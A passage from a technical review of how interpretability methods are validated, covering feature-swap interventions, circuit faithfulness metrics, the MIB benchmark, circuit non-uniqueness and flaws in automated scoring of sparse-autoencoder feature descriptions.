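Birardi and Paulo ran 44,596 interventions to test such swaps in Gemma 2 2B. To swap Indiana for Minnesota, they gave the model the prompt about the state containing Fort Wayne, suppressed the groups for Indiana and amplified groups from the graph of a Minnesota prompt. The model's answer changed from "Indianapolis" to one beginning with "St", for Saint Paul. The default multipliers were −2 for the suppressed features and 20 for the amplified ones. Attention could change during the interventions, although the graphs came from a copy of the model with frozen attention.

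They used two controls. One was a matched random set of features from outside the labelled groups. For the other, they selected features from the graph, starting with the most influential, until their total influence equalled that of the labelled groups. The table shows how often each method produced the intended answer.

| Domain | Pairs | Labelled groups | Random features | Most influential features |
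|---|---|---|---|---|
| US state capitals | 2,450 | 72.8% | 0.7% | 4.2% |
| Authors of books | 90 | 77.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| Founders of companies | 132 | 41.7% | 7.6% | 1.1% |
| First names of painters | 90 | 18.9% | 1.1% | 7.1% |

The paintings result is weak. The last control covered only 56 of the 90 pairs. The labelled groups succeeded on 16.1% of those 56, and the difference from the control could easily be due to chance. First names such as "Claude" may be hard to produce this way because they have many associations besides painting. In one attempt, even amplifying 195 features hardly raised the probability of "Pablo".

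The scoring rule is also lenient, accepting the first piece of the answer or, with a few exceptions, any one of its content words anywhere in the continuation. One painting swap counted as a success even though "Claude" peaked at a probability of about 6% and the original painter's name still dominated. But the same rule applied to the controls, so its leniency can't explain the large gaps in the first two rows.

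Some failed interventions helped show what was wrong with a label. Birardi and Paulo amplified a group labelled "company" to make the model name the founder of Oculus instead of the founder of Microsoft, but the model wrote "Rift", an Oculus product. The group evidently represented the product more than the company. Amplifying the Kansas features produced "Hutchinson", a city in Kansas, instead of the capital, Topeka.

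### Keeping the best attempt for each pair

The rates for the labelled groups count a pair as a success if any of seven combinations of groups worked. For capitals, the combinations were the city, state or capital group alone, any two of them, or all three. If a combination failed at the default strength, the program could also try other strengths. The next table shows how much this choice matters.

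| Domain | All three groups | Best fixed combination | Best attempt for each pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| US state capitals | 31.5% | 43.6% | 72.8% |
| Authors of books | 5.6% | 66.7% | 77.8% |
| Founders of companies | 23.5% | 34.1% | 41.7% |
| First names of painters | 3.3% | 6.7% | 18.9% |

For capitals, choosing the combination separately for each pair gave 69.8%, and also varying the strength added only three points. The best fixed combination was the state and capital groups. Adding the city group made the results worse, probably because that group represents the model's input rather than the output it should produce next.

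A label is most useful if it lets people predict what an intervention will do. By that standard, 43.6% is a better estimate than 72.8%, because the higher figure requires knowing which attempt succeeded. Even 43.6% is slightly too high, since Birardi and Paulo chose the best fixed combination using the same swaps they scored it on.

The controls had fewer attempts. Random features were tested in three sets with the search over strengths, and the most influential features were tested in a single combination with the same search. The published figures for random features are inconsistent. The success rate for capitals at the default strength is 4.6% in one place and 0.2% in another, and the rate after keeping the best attempt is 0.7%. Keeping the best attempt can't lower a success rate, so at least one of these figures is wrong or uses a different definition. If seven attempts succeeded independently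 at 0.2% each, about 1.4% of pairs would have at least one success. At 4.6% each, about 28% would. Extra attempts could therefore account for some of the gap, but probably not most of it.

The experiment that fixed the target as Dallas gives better evidence on this point. Interventions using automatic groups changed the answer to "Austin" for 40 of the 49 other states, and those using human groups did so for 38. Shuffling the labels on the human features, which changed the features that each of the seven combinations amplified, reduced this to none. Using the 100 most influential features worked for 6 states. The labels matter, at least for this one target. But the result doesn't show that human groups would do as well on their own, because the automatic pipeline supplied the suppressed features in every condition, about 1,250 per state on average.

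An earlier version of the same experiment shows how sensitive such comparisons are to their design. Birardi and Paulo first used the automatic labels to form the seven combinations from the 200 most influential features, and this succeeded for 82% of the states. When they amplified all 200 features together, the rate fell to 2%. The second version is a fairer test of influence without labels, but it also allowed one attempt instead of seven, so the drop could come from losing the labels, the extra attempts, or both.

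### Switching labelled groups off and doubling them

Arora and colleagues tested ADAG's groups by setting all the neurons in a group to zero. On the Dallas prompt, Llama 3.1 8B normally gives "Austin" a probability of 96.5%. Without the "capital city first token" group, the top answer became "Texas", at 93.4%. Without the "Dallas Texas" group, "Austin" fell to 52.7% and "Oklahoma" rose to 22.1%. Removing "not[southern capitals]", a group labelled as suppressing such answers, raised "Austin" to 98.4%.

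All three changes agree with the labels, and most other groups had little effect. But the test can't confirm that the model works in two steps, because ADAG put the Dallas and Texas neurons in one group. Removing both at once would weaken "Austin" whether the model uses Texas as an intermediate step or links Dallas to Austin directly.

Patel and colleagues ran a similar test on the groups for the intermediate state or country in their 100 prompts. Suppressing the group lowered the probability of the right capital, and doubling it raised that probability, including on prompts the model had originally answered wrongly.

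ADAG's most practical test used a prompt that sometimes led Llama to give harmful medical advice. Arora and colleagues traced more than 150 variants of the prompt and sorted the neurons into 20 groups. They then switched off or doubled one group at a time and sampled 50 answers for each intervention. The share of harmful answers, 28% without intervention, ranged from 0% to 90% depending on the group and the change, so some of the groups affect this behaviour.

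The labels were less reliable than the groups. Switching off a group labelled as a safety redirect raised the rate to 88%, as the label suggests. But switching off a group labelled as deflecting for safety lowered the rate to 0%, and switching off one labelled as framing unsafe advice raised it to 56%. Both of these results are the opposite of what the labels suggest, so they show that the groups matter but don't support their labels.

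### Why random features are a weak control

Showing that a group of features has a larger effect than random features doesn't show that the group carries information specific to the prompt. *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?* (Yavuz, 2026) demonstrated this with Qwen3-0.6B, a small open-weight model, and ten two-option questions asking for a capital. Setting 12 selected neurons to zero reduced the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to 12 random neurons had almost no effect. The result also held for rephrased and new questions. By the usual standards, the selected neurons seemed to be part of how the model recalls capitals.

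Yavuz then replaced the neurons' activations with those from other capital questions, and almost nothing changed. The activations were nearly the same on every question. The model depended on this constant signal, but there was no evidence that the neurons carried information about Paris or any other capital. Unlike a random control, a test with activations from similar prompts can detect this.

A second experiment used two-step questions, such as one that leads from *The Lion King* to its hero, Simba, and then to the villain, Scar. Yavuz copied the activations of 12 neurons from the first-step question, whose answer is Simba, into the full question. In three small models, this made the intermediate answer more likely than the final one for 28 of 32 questions, while copying random neurons' activations never did. The copied activations raised the intermediate answer's score and lowered the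 final answer's. However, activations from an unrelated two-step question also removed most of the preference for the right answer, so part of the effect was general disruption.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Swaps test one group at a time. To test a whole circuit, researchers let it run normally and replace the activations everywhere else. Kevin Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria for judging a circuit in *Interpretability in the Wild*, their 2023 paper on indirect object identification. Let *m*(*X*) be the measure of the behaviour when only the parts in *X* run normally, *M* the whole model, *C* the circuit, and *A* \ *B* the parts of *A* not in *B*.

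- **Faithfulness:** the circuit alone reproduces the behaviour. *m*(*C*) should be close to *m*(*M*), which gives a faithfulness score close to 1.
- **Completeness:** the circuit leaves out nothing that matters. For every subset *K* of the circuit, |*m*(*C* \ *K*) − *m*(*M* \ *K*)| should be small.
- **Minimality:** the circuit contains nothing superfluous. For every part *v* of the circuit, there should be a subset *K* of the other parts for which |*m*(*C* \ (*K* ∪ {*v*})) − *m*(*C* \ *K*)| is large.

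Completeness matters because language models have backup components that take over when others fail. Suppose a circuit contains attention head A but not its backup, B. With A running, the circuit and the whole model both score 4, so the circuit seems to match the model perfectly. If researchers remove A from both, the whole model still scores 3 because of B, but the circuit drops to 1. The difference of 2 shows that the circuit is missing the backup.

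The minimality test needs the subset *K* for a similar reason. If the circuit contains both A and B but needs at least one of them, removing either alone may change nothing, and removing B has a visible effect only once A is gone. Checking every subset soon becomes impossible, since the number doubles with each added part and reaches 4,096 at 12 parts, so in practice researchers test only some of them.

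### The ablation changes the score

Measured faithfulness also depends on how researchers switch off parts of the model. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust* (Miller, Chughtai and Saunders, 2024) compared seven earlier studies and found that no two used the same procedure. The studies differed in whether they replaced whole components or single connections, whether the replacement values were averages or came from another prompt, and whether they treated all token positions alike.

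They then retested the published circuit for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small. The original study had found that the circuit recovered 87% of the model's logit difference. Replacing connections instead of whole components raised the score, and when the test also followed the circuit's token positions, the median was well above 100%. Replacing the rest of the model at every position lowered the score. So did using values from other prompts instead of averages, although for single connections this difference wasn't statistically significant. Some procedures gave scores below zero, meaning that the circuit gave the wrong name a higher logit than the correct one.

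A circuit's faithfulness score also depends on whether the results are averaged before or after dividing. Suppose the logit difference on two prompts is 4 and 1 for the full model, and 3 and 1.5 for the circuit. Dividing the averages gives 2.25 / 2.5 = 90%. Averaging the two ratios, 75% and 150%, gives 112.5%. The original study divided the averages, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores by averaging the ratios. They also found large differences between prompts, so a circuit can be faithful on average while failing on many individual prompts. An average score is therefore little help in explaining a single reply.

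These choices partly determine what the circuit has to account for. Replacing an activation with zeros removes all its information, including the general information that the next word should be a name, so the circuit must account for why the model outputs a name at all. Replacing it with values from a similar prompt keeps whatever the two prompts have in common, so the circuit only has to account for which name the model outputs. Miller and colleagues recommend describing the procedure exactly and stating which task the circuit should perform. If a circuit consists of connections, researchers should test it by replacing connections.

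Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) show in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* how much this last recommendation matters. A common shortcut keeps all of a component's outgoing connections if the method selected any of them, so the test runs a much larger circuit than the one the method found. In their experiments, the shortcut raised apparent accuracy by up to 85 percentage points.

### Models with built-in circuits

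Researchers also test methods on models whose circuits they already know, because neither agreement with an expert's circuit nor a high faithfulness score proves that a method found the right parts. The compiler Tracr turns a short program into the weights of a tiny transformer, so researchers know from the program which connections the model needs.

Even when a circuit is known in advance, which connections belong to it depends on the ablation method. Miller and colleagues examined a Tracr model that computes the share of characters so far that are "x". One connection carries only the positions of the tokens, which are the same for every input. Replacing its values with zeros removes this information and breaks the model, while replacing them with values from another input preserves it. The connection therefore belongs to the circuit only when zeros are used.

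This explains why ACDC did poorly on Tracr models when it used values from corrupted inputs. Conmy and colleagues had compared its output with the circuit that is correct for zeros. When Miller and colleagues compared it with the circuit that is correct for corrupted inputs, ACDC recovered the circuit perfectly, as did the two other methods they tested, which they had adapted to work on connections. A method can therefore score poorly on a known circuit because the reference circuit is wrong for the replacement values used.

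Compiled transformers are also much tidier than trained ones. InterpBench, a collection of small models released in 2024, is more realistic because its developers trained the models with gradient descent while forcing them to compute answers through a chosen circuit. The models still perform simple algorithmic tasks, and the training discourages the backup routes that make real language models hard to analyse. Success on these models is a minimum requirement for a method, but it is weak evidence of accuracy on a large chatbot.

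### The MIB benchmark

*MIB* (2025) introduced the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, which compares methods on ordinary language models using fixed tasks and prompt pairs and a private test set. Its four models range from GPT-2 Small to Llama 3.1 8B, and its circuit tasks are indirect object identification, arithmetic, simple multiple-choice questions and school science questions.

Each method submits circuits of nine sizes, from 0.1% to 50% of the model. The benchmark computes the faithfulness *f* at each size *k* and summarises the curve in two ways:

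CPR = ∫ *f*(*C*ₖ) d*k*

CMD = ∫ |1 − *f*(*C*ₖ)| d*k*

The circuit performance ratio (CPR) rises as a circuit favours the right answer more strongly, even beyond the strength of the model's own preference. The circuit–model distance (CMD) is zero when the circuit and the model favour the right answer equally strongly. If *f* were 2 at every circuit size, CPR would be 2, which is excellent, but CMD would be 1, which is poor. CMD is the better measure for explanation, since a faithful circuit should include the parts of the model that work against the right answer.

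*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) reports the results of a competition on the benchmark, in which three teams entered eight new methods for finding circuits. The table gives CMD for some of the methods (lower is better). The last column shows how well they recovered the known circuit of an InterpBench model (higher is better).

| Method | Indirect objects, GPT-2 | Indirect objects, Llama | Multiple choice, Llama | Hard science questions, Llama | Known circuit |
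|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random scores | 0.75 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.44 |
| EAP, average activations | 0.29 | 0.04 | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.78 |
| EAP, paired prompts | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.18 | 0.73 |
| EAP-IG, blended inputs | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.14 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
| EAP-IG, blended activations | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.81 |
| New selection method | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.45 | – | – |

The new selection method computes the scores repeatedly on resampled data and drops connections whose effect keeps changing sign. It was among the best on several tasks but did badly on multiple-choice questions in Llama. Another team combined the scores of four existing methods and reached a CPR of 2.43 on GPT-2, compared with 1.85 for EAP-IG with blended inputs. Patching each connection directly had already reached 2.30, so for this model the combination mainly made up for the lower accuracy of the faster estimates.

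People can read only the smallest circuits, and a CMD of 0.01 does not show that those circuits work. The score is an area over all circuit sizes, so circuits with less than 1% of the connections have little effect on it. A method whose circuits failed completely below 1% and worked perfectly above it would score about 0.01.

The ranking also changes with the test. EAP with average activations did better than EAP with paired prompts on the known circuit, but much worse on GPT-2. The benchmark used paired prompts to evaluate all the circuits, which favors methods that also use them to find circuits. A live pipeline usually has no paired prompt, so the results with average activations may be more relevant.

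### Several circuits for the same behaviour

All these tests measure whether a circuit is good enough, and many different circuits may pass. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, studied networks small enough for them to check every possible circuit. One network had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which outputs 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

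They found 85 circuits that reproduced the network's output perfectly. They then looked for ways to interpret each circuit's neurons as logic gates that fitted all the activations, and found an average of 536 per circuit, or 45,543 in total. Working in the other direction, they started from two algorithms for XOR and tested by intervention whether the network implemented them. Both algorithms passed perfectly, in 159 different arrangements in total.

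When the researchers widened the networks' hidden layers from two neurons to five, the median number of circuit interpretations rose from 38 to 910,000. Training a network on several tasks at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Preferring the simplest circuit still left more than one candidate.

These were toy networks, but Yavuz found something similar in small language models. In the two-step questions, the full set of 12 neurons was rarely necessary. Testing all 4,096 subsets showed that as few as four neurons could change "Scar" to "Simba" in one model. For 17 of the 28 questions whose answer changed, either of two subsets with no neurons in common could change it. This was more common when the model only slightly preferred the right answer, although Yavuz chose the cutoff for "slightly" after seeing some of the results. A successful intervention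 therefore shows that a set of neurons is sufficient to change the answer, but other neurons may be just as able to change it.

### How circuits vary with data and settings

Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, treat a circuit as an estimate from a sample. A connection's importance is its average effect over all prompts of a certain kind, which researchers estimate from the prompts they have. They then keep the connections whose estimates pass a threshold, so a small change in an estimate can add or remove part of the circuit.

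To measure this, they drew 100 new samples from each dataset and repeated the whole search, using GPT-2 Small and two versions of Llama 3.2 1B. They also rephrased prompts and changed the settings. The circuits from EAP and EAP-IG varied greatly under nearly all of these changes. The gradient approximation was only part of the cause, because effects measured exactly by patching, on indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, still differed widely from prompt to prompt. They recommend resampling the data routinely and publishing a circuit's stability along with its faithfulness.

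Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how this variation affects the final explanation. The study was motivated by the EU's AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document how those systems work. Such documentation is of little use if a second analyst would write something incompatible. Mahale combined settings from published tools in 15,840 ways, all for indirect object identification in GPT-2 Small, and used a fixed rule to turn each resulting circuit into a short statement about which layers were responsible and how widely the computation was spread.

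Of the 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit. Two randomly chosen circuits led to different statements 73.2% of the time. About 48% of the circuits implied that the behaviour comes mainly from early layers and 44% that it comes mainly from late layers, and these conclusions contradict each other. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections.

Part of this disagreement comes from comparing circuits of very different sizes, from 10 connections to 10,000. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statements, the disagreement fell to 27.1%. For random circuits of the same sizes, it was 38.2%. The search therefore finds some real structure, but not enough for two analysts to count on reaching the same conclusion.

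### Replies to the non-uniqueness argument

Méloux and colleagues suggest that uniqueness may not be necessary. If the purpose is to predict or control the model, any circuit that does this reliably is good enough. Similarly, the Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions of classical mechanics describe different quantities but give the same predictions. This argument works for someone who wants to steer a model. It is less helpful to an overseer who needs to know whether a model took a particular step, because valid circuits may differ on whether they include that step.

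Makou and colleagues argue that circuits can differ in structure while doing the same thing. They used ACDC to find 75 circuits for a copying task in five Pythia models, with prompts built from common, less common or rare tokens. The circuits varied even between repeated runs on the same kind of token, but connections found with one kind of token also helped with the others. In all models except the smallest, a core that appeared in most of the circuits recovered at least 99% of their performance. To check that their tests could detect real differences, the researchers trained small transformers to use two separate mechanisms, and the tests distinguished the two.

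Mahale disputes that this explains the variation in GPT-2, because the circuits in that study didn't behave alike. Their functional agreement, measured by Cohen's κ, was 0.015, barely above chance. However, Makou and colleagues changed the inputs and kept the search method, whereas Mahale also changed the ablation and the measure of success. If Miller and colleagues are right that these choices partly define the task, some of Mahale's circuits are for different tasks, and there is no reason to expect them to agree. Even then, it would be a mistake to present one of them as the explanation. Both studies used small models and very few tasks.

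Better methods can remove some of the instability. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) presents CEAP, a variant of edge attribution patching. Its circuits were about as faithful as those of EAP-IG and at least as stable when the researchers resampled the data. The study also found that differently worded templates for the same task activate different circuits, so mixing them in one dataset creates variation unrelated to the search method. Because one explanation can fit many circuits, *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (2026) compares whole families of circuits instead of single ones.

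A live pipeline avoids one source of the problem, sampling error, because it explains a single prompt. For that prompt and one choice of replacement values, a component's effect has a definite value. Different replacement values, output measures or pruning thresholds can still change the graph. Makou and colleagues suggest repeating the search and keeping only the connections that most runs select. ADAG takes about 9 to 35 seconds to trace a short prompt, so an operator could trace it several times with different settings and show the user only the steps that appear in most of the graphs.

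## Control experiments on automatic feature descriptions

Researchers can test a few groups of features by intervention, but a dictionary may contain millions. The names in an attribution graph come from written descriptions of the features. To check these descriptions in bulk, researchers score how well each one predicts where its feature is active. Since 2025, control experiments have found similar scores for descriptions of features in models that had learned nothing, and even higher scores for simple rules that ignore the description. A high score is therefore not enough to show that a feature stands for something the model has learned, although people often read it that way.

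### Writing and scoring a description

A pipeline runs the model over a large collection of text, saves the passages on which a feature is most active, and asks a language model what they have in common. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) used a typical version of this method in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*. GPT-4o-mini read up to 15 passages and wrote a short description, such as "math expressions". A second copy then received the description and 100 passages, half of which activated the feature, and judged whether each one did. The score was the share of passages it judged correctly.

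In simulation, which OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023, a language model reads the description and predicts the feature's activation at every token. The score is the correlation between the real activations *a* and the predictions *p*:

*r* = Σ(*a* − *ā*)(*p* − *p̄*) / √(Σ(*a* − *ā*)² · Σ(*p* − *p̄*)²)

Suppose the description is "cities in Texas" and the text is "flights between Dallas and Austin", with one token per word. The real activations are 0, 0, 6, 0 and 4. If the model predicts 0, 0, 5, 0 and 5, the correlation is 30/√(32 × 30), or 0.97. Given the wrong description "air travel", it might predict 5 for "flights" and 0 elsewhere, which gives a correlation of −0.40.

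Detection and fuzzing need only yes-or-no answers, so they cost less. In detection, the judge reads whole passages and decides whether each contains a token that activates the feature. In fuzzing, some tokens carry marks, and the judge decides whether the marked tokens fit the description. The usual score is balanced accuracy:

balanced accuracy = ½ × (share of activating passages accepted + share of other passages rejected)

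Neuronpedia's stored tests for GPT-2 Small use 20 activating passages and 5 others. If a judge in a detection test accepts 16 of the 20 and rejects 4 of the 5, its balanced accuracy is ½ × (0.8 + 0.8) = 0.8. A judge that accepted everything would be right 20 times out of 25 but have a balanced accuracy of 0.5. In a fuzzing test of the same feature, the judge should accept the sentence about flights with "Dallas" and "Austin" marked, and reject a recipe with "flour" and "bowl" marked. If it accepts 18 of the 20 and rejects 3 of the 5, its balanced accuracy is 0.75.

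### Models with random weights

In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) applied these tests to untrained models. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and replaced the weights with random numbers of the same mean and variance. They trained SAEs on the activations of the original and random versions, and had Llama 3.1 70B describe and score 100 features from each SAE.

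The fuzzing scores of the trained and random versions overlapped in the largest model, but the random versions scored lower in the smallest models. As a further control, the researchers replaced each token's embedding with new noise each time the token appeared, and the scores fell close to chance.

The judge may have been right. In the random models, most features responded to one token or a few, and a description such as "the word 'because'" predicts very well when such a feature will respond. Random layers still pass on information about which token they received. The description can therefore be accurate even though the feature reveals nothing about what the model learned.

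Heap and colleagues found a number that does separate the two kinds of model. For each feature, they calculated what share *p* of its total activation fell on each distinct token, and then the entropy of those shares:

*H* = −Σ *p* log₂ *p*

A feature active on a single word has an entropy of 0 bits, and one spread evenly over eight different words has an entropy of 3 bits. In trained models, entropy rose in later layers, where features are usually more abstract, while in random models it tended to stay lower. High entropy doesn't guarantee that a feature represents an abstract concept, since features in the noise control also had consistently high entropy.

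### Random directions in a trained model

Korznikov and colleagues left the trained model, mostly Gemma 2 2B, unchanged and introduced randomness into the SAE. In one control, they kept each feature's direction in the decoder, the part that rebuilds the activation, close to its random starting direction, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.8. The descriptions of these features scored 0.88 on average, compared with 0.90 for a normally trained SAE. The scores come from one training run and 200 features per SAE.

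These "random" features were only partly random. A direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a learned direction, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. Two random directions in Gemma's 2,304 dimensions typically have a similarity of about 0.02, so 0.6 allows substantial learning. The encoder, which determines the activations that the descriptions have to predict, could also learn freely.

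A better control for descriptions is to freeze the encoder at random values. Korznikov and colleagues also did this, and only about 30% of the features scored above 0.7, so the description score does fall when a feature's activation pattern is random. But the score barely differs between a normal SAE and one with heavily restricted directions, so a score near 0.9 doesn't show that an SAE has found the right directions. Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not a verdict on SAEs.

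### Changing the settings

The same feature can also get very different scores from two runs of the same test. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, measured this on Pythia-160M and Apertus-8B, an open model from Switzerland. They changed one setting at a time and calculated the intraclass correlation, the share of the variation in scores that comes from stable differences between features:

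ICC = variance between features / (variance between features + variance within features)

If the variance between features is 0.03 and the variance of one feature's scores across runs is 0.01, the ICC is 0.75. Researchers usually consider this good and values below 0.5 poor. Estimates can fall slightly below zero when two scores for the same feature agree no better than scores for different features. The table gives the results for Pythia first and Apertus second.

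| Setting changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 0.03 / 0.16 | 0.15 / 0.41 | 0.08 / 0.02 |
| Random draw of examples | −0.02 / −0.05 | 0.18 / 0.07 | 0.35 / 0.16 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57 / 0.44 | 0.75 / 0.85 | 0.30 / 0.13 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 / 0.93 | 0.82 / 0.93 | 0.24 / 0.27 |

The second row is the most worrying, because there is no reason to prefer one random draw to another. A low value in the first row can be legitimate, since a feature for computer code may not activate on Wikipedia text. But scores were also unstable between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections of text.

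Together, the settings accounted for more of the variation than SAE design did, for every metric and both models. For simulation on Pythia, the draw alone accounted for 59% and design for less than 7%. Design accounted for at most 11%, for detection on Apertus, where the text collection accounted for 50%. The study compared only three designs, and including a much better or worse one would have raised the share for design.

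This noise matters less for comparing whole SAEs than for reading one graph. If the draw shifts each feature's score by about 0.2, the average over 250 features shifts by about 0.2/√250 = 0.013. Averages can still vary between text collections, and the mean simulation score for Pythia ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across four of them. A person reading an attribution graph relies on a few dozen individual labels, whose errors don't average out. In the simulation and detection tests, the ten highest-scoring features from one draw overlapped with the ten from another about as much as two random sets of ten would, which is 0.4 shared features on average when there are 250 to choose from.

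Operators can't avoid the extra runs by checking whether the descriptions are similar. Van der Ben and colleagues found that similarity stayed high even when the descriptions' scores changed a lot.

### Counting the marks

An unstable score might still measure the right thing, but with noise. In *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) looked for a different problem, test items that give away their own answers. Varying the settings wouldn't reveal this flaw if every setting contained it.

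The clearest example is in the fuzzing tests stored on Neuronpedia. In an activating passage, the software marks every token whose activation is at least 30% of the highest in that passage. In each of the other passages it marks *n* tokens, where *n* is the average number of active tokens in the activating passages, rounded up. These procedures don't match, because the software counts active tokens below the 30% threshold towards *n* but doesn't mark them in the activating passages.

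Suppose each activating passage contains activations of 10, 2 and 1, with zeros elsewhere. Only the 10 reaches the threshold of 3, so each activating passage has one mark. The average number of active tokens is three, so each of the other passages has three marks. Someone could then answer every item correctly by counting the marks, without reading the text or the description.

In the real tests, activating passages had 1.9 marks on average and the others had 3.6. Chen's rule rejects a passage if it has exactly *n* marks and accepts it otherwise. On 1,001 stored runs covering 500 features of GPT-2 Small, the rule's balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the language models that had read the descriptions.

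This comparison slightly favours the rule, because *n* comes from activations that the language models never saw. Chen therefore tried a version without *n*, which accepts any passage with fewer marks than the most heavily marked passage in the run. It scored 0.905. On 500 further features, with the rule fixed in advance, it scored 0.902 and the language models scored 0.844. The result is less certain for Gemma 2 2B, which had only 27 stored runs. On those runs, the original rule scored 0.981 and the language models 0.794, but the version without *n* was not clearly better than the language models.

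Neuronpedia stores the judges' answers but not the marks, so Chen had to reconstruct the marks. The reconstruction looks sound, because a version of the scoring software produced the same marks and reproduced the stored order of the items in all 2,030 runs. Nobody outside Neuronpedia can confirm that the site used this exact version.

Chen found other giveaways:

- **Position:** Neuronpedia's GPT-2 passages are 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of the activating ones the activation peaks at the ninth token. Predicting 1 for that token and 0 for the rest gives an average simulation score of 0.732.
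- **Fixed marks:** The current version of delphi, the scoring software that grew out of the work by Paulo and colleagues, always marks the same position in a non-activating passage of a given length. A rule that checks this position scores 0.978.
- **Passage averages:** OpenAI's 2023 simulation tests mix highly active passages with random ones, so a prediction can earn credit for identifying the right passages without identifying the right tokens.

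The last of these is a property of the correlation itself, which splits into two terms:

*r* = *r*(within) · √(1 − η²) · √(1 − η̂²) + *r*(between) · η · η̂

Here η² is the share of the variance in real activations that lies between passages, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. *r*(within) is the correlation after subtracting each passage's average, and *r*(between) is the correlation of the averages. If a prediction gives every token in a passage the same value, η̂ is 1 and the first term disappears, but the score can still be as high as η. For 400 neurons of GPT-2 XL, η averaged 0.288, while GPT-4's simulations scored 0.160. Predicting each passage's true average for all of its tokens would therefore have scored higher than GPT-4. Real simulators don't have those averages, so 0.288 is an upper limit on the average score for this kind of prediction.

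### Levels and rankings

The language models may not have used these giveaways. To check, Chen rebuilt the fuzzing items so that both kinds of passage had the same pattern of marks. The counting rule's score dropped to 0.499, but Llama 3.1 70B's score changed by only 0.001, so it apparently hadn't been counting. Gemini 2.0 Flash may have used the position of the marks. It accepted activating passages 24 percentage points less often when the middle token was unmarked, although those passages could also have been harder to judge.

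A score of 0.838 is little evidence of a description's quality if a rule that ignores the description can score 0.969 on the same items. To measure what the descriptions contribute, Chen replaced them with wrong ones for 49 GPT-2 features. The test used ordinary web text, cut at random points into 64-token passages to remove the position cue. The simulator was Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers instead of writing text. Its average correlation was 0.331 when given the real descriptions and 0.013 when given shuffled ones. For Llama 3.1 8B, the averages were 0.194 and 0.019.

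Automatic descriptions therefore carry information about where features are active. Jev's correlation was 0.331, of which 0.285 came from picking out tokens within passages. The full correlation corresponds to only about 11% of the variation in activation. For the same features, Jev scored 0.478 on Neuronpedia's stored passages. A further experiment showed that the score was higher because those passages are shorter, not because the peak activation is centred in them.

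The overall level of the scores can be misleading even when their ranking is correct, just as adding ten points to every exam mark leaves the order of the students unchanged. A giveaway changes the ranking only if the judge uses it and it helps some features or dictionaries more than others. Chen found a rank correlation of 0.73 between Jev's rankings of the 49 features on the stored passages and on web text. The scores on the stored passages correlated less strongly, at 0.51, with those of the rule that always predicts the middle token. By a criterion set in advance, this did not count as harm to the ranking.

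The test may have been too weak to find harm. Chen planted a position cue in real data, and with half the features affected, the criterion detected harm in none of 200 attempts. However, the cue hardly changed the order of the features, so there was little harm to detect.

Chen also rescored a comparison by Paulo and colleagues, who had reported median fuzzing scores of 0.76 for a dictionary of 131,000 features in Gemma 2 9B and 0.73 for one of 16,000. With Llama as the judge, removing the mark cues changed the gap by only 0.004. But the smaller dictionary scored higher with Llama, and the true difference could be zero, so the rescoring neither confirms nor refutes the published order. Rankings of individual features are more doubtful because of the noise that van der Ben and colleagues measured.

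### Inputs and effects

All of these scores concern what activates a feature. Someone reading an attribution graph also wants to know what effect the feature has, and the usual descriptions aren't tested for that. *From Input to Output* presents an agent called DAFI (Dual-End Agentic Feature Interpretation), which writes one description of a feature's inputs and another of its effect on the output. For 215 of 250 SAE features from Gemma 2 2B, both descriptions passed their tests.

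| Relation between input and output | Share | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Same meaning | 29.3% | Active on construction materials; promotes "mortar" and "limestone" |
| Different but related | 63.7% | Active on tourism; promotes "Malibu", "Kauai" and "Puglia" |
| No established connection | 7.0% | Active on "progress"; promotes British forms such as "whilst" |

The last two rows add up to the study's main result, that 70.7% of the features have different input and output meanings. A label can still be accurate when the two meanings differ, because a language model has to predict what comes next, and a text about tourism often goes on to name a destination. The percentage also depends on how the pairs were sorted. The researchers did this with a language model's help, and the line between "same" and "related" is partly subjective.

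Even when a feature's effect is related to its label, the label can mislead a reader. One feature was active on "alone" and had the label "Isolation and individualism" on Neuronpedia, but it promoted "horrible", "disgusting" and "cruel". Someone who saw only the label would not expect the feature to make the model's language harsher. Supernode labels built from such descriptions can mislead in the same way.

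Liu and Deng (2026), in *What Does a Sparse Autoencoder Feature Do?*, read both ends directly from the weights:

input score of token *t* = *w*(in) · *e*ₜ

output score of token *t* = norm(*w*(out)) · *u*ₜ

Here *w*(in) is the direction the SAE's encoder detects, and *w*(out) is the direction its decoder adds. *e*ₜ is the token's embedding, and *u*ₜ is the vector the model uses to compute the token's logit. These products require neither a text corpus nor a second language model, so they suit a pipeline that has to describe a new feature during a conversation.

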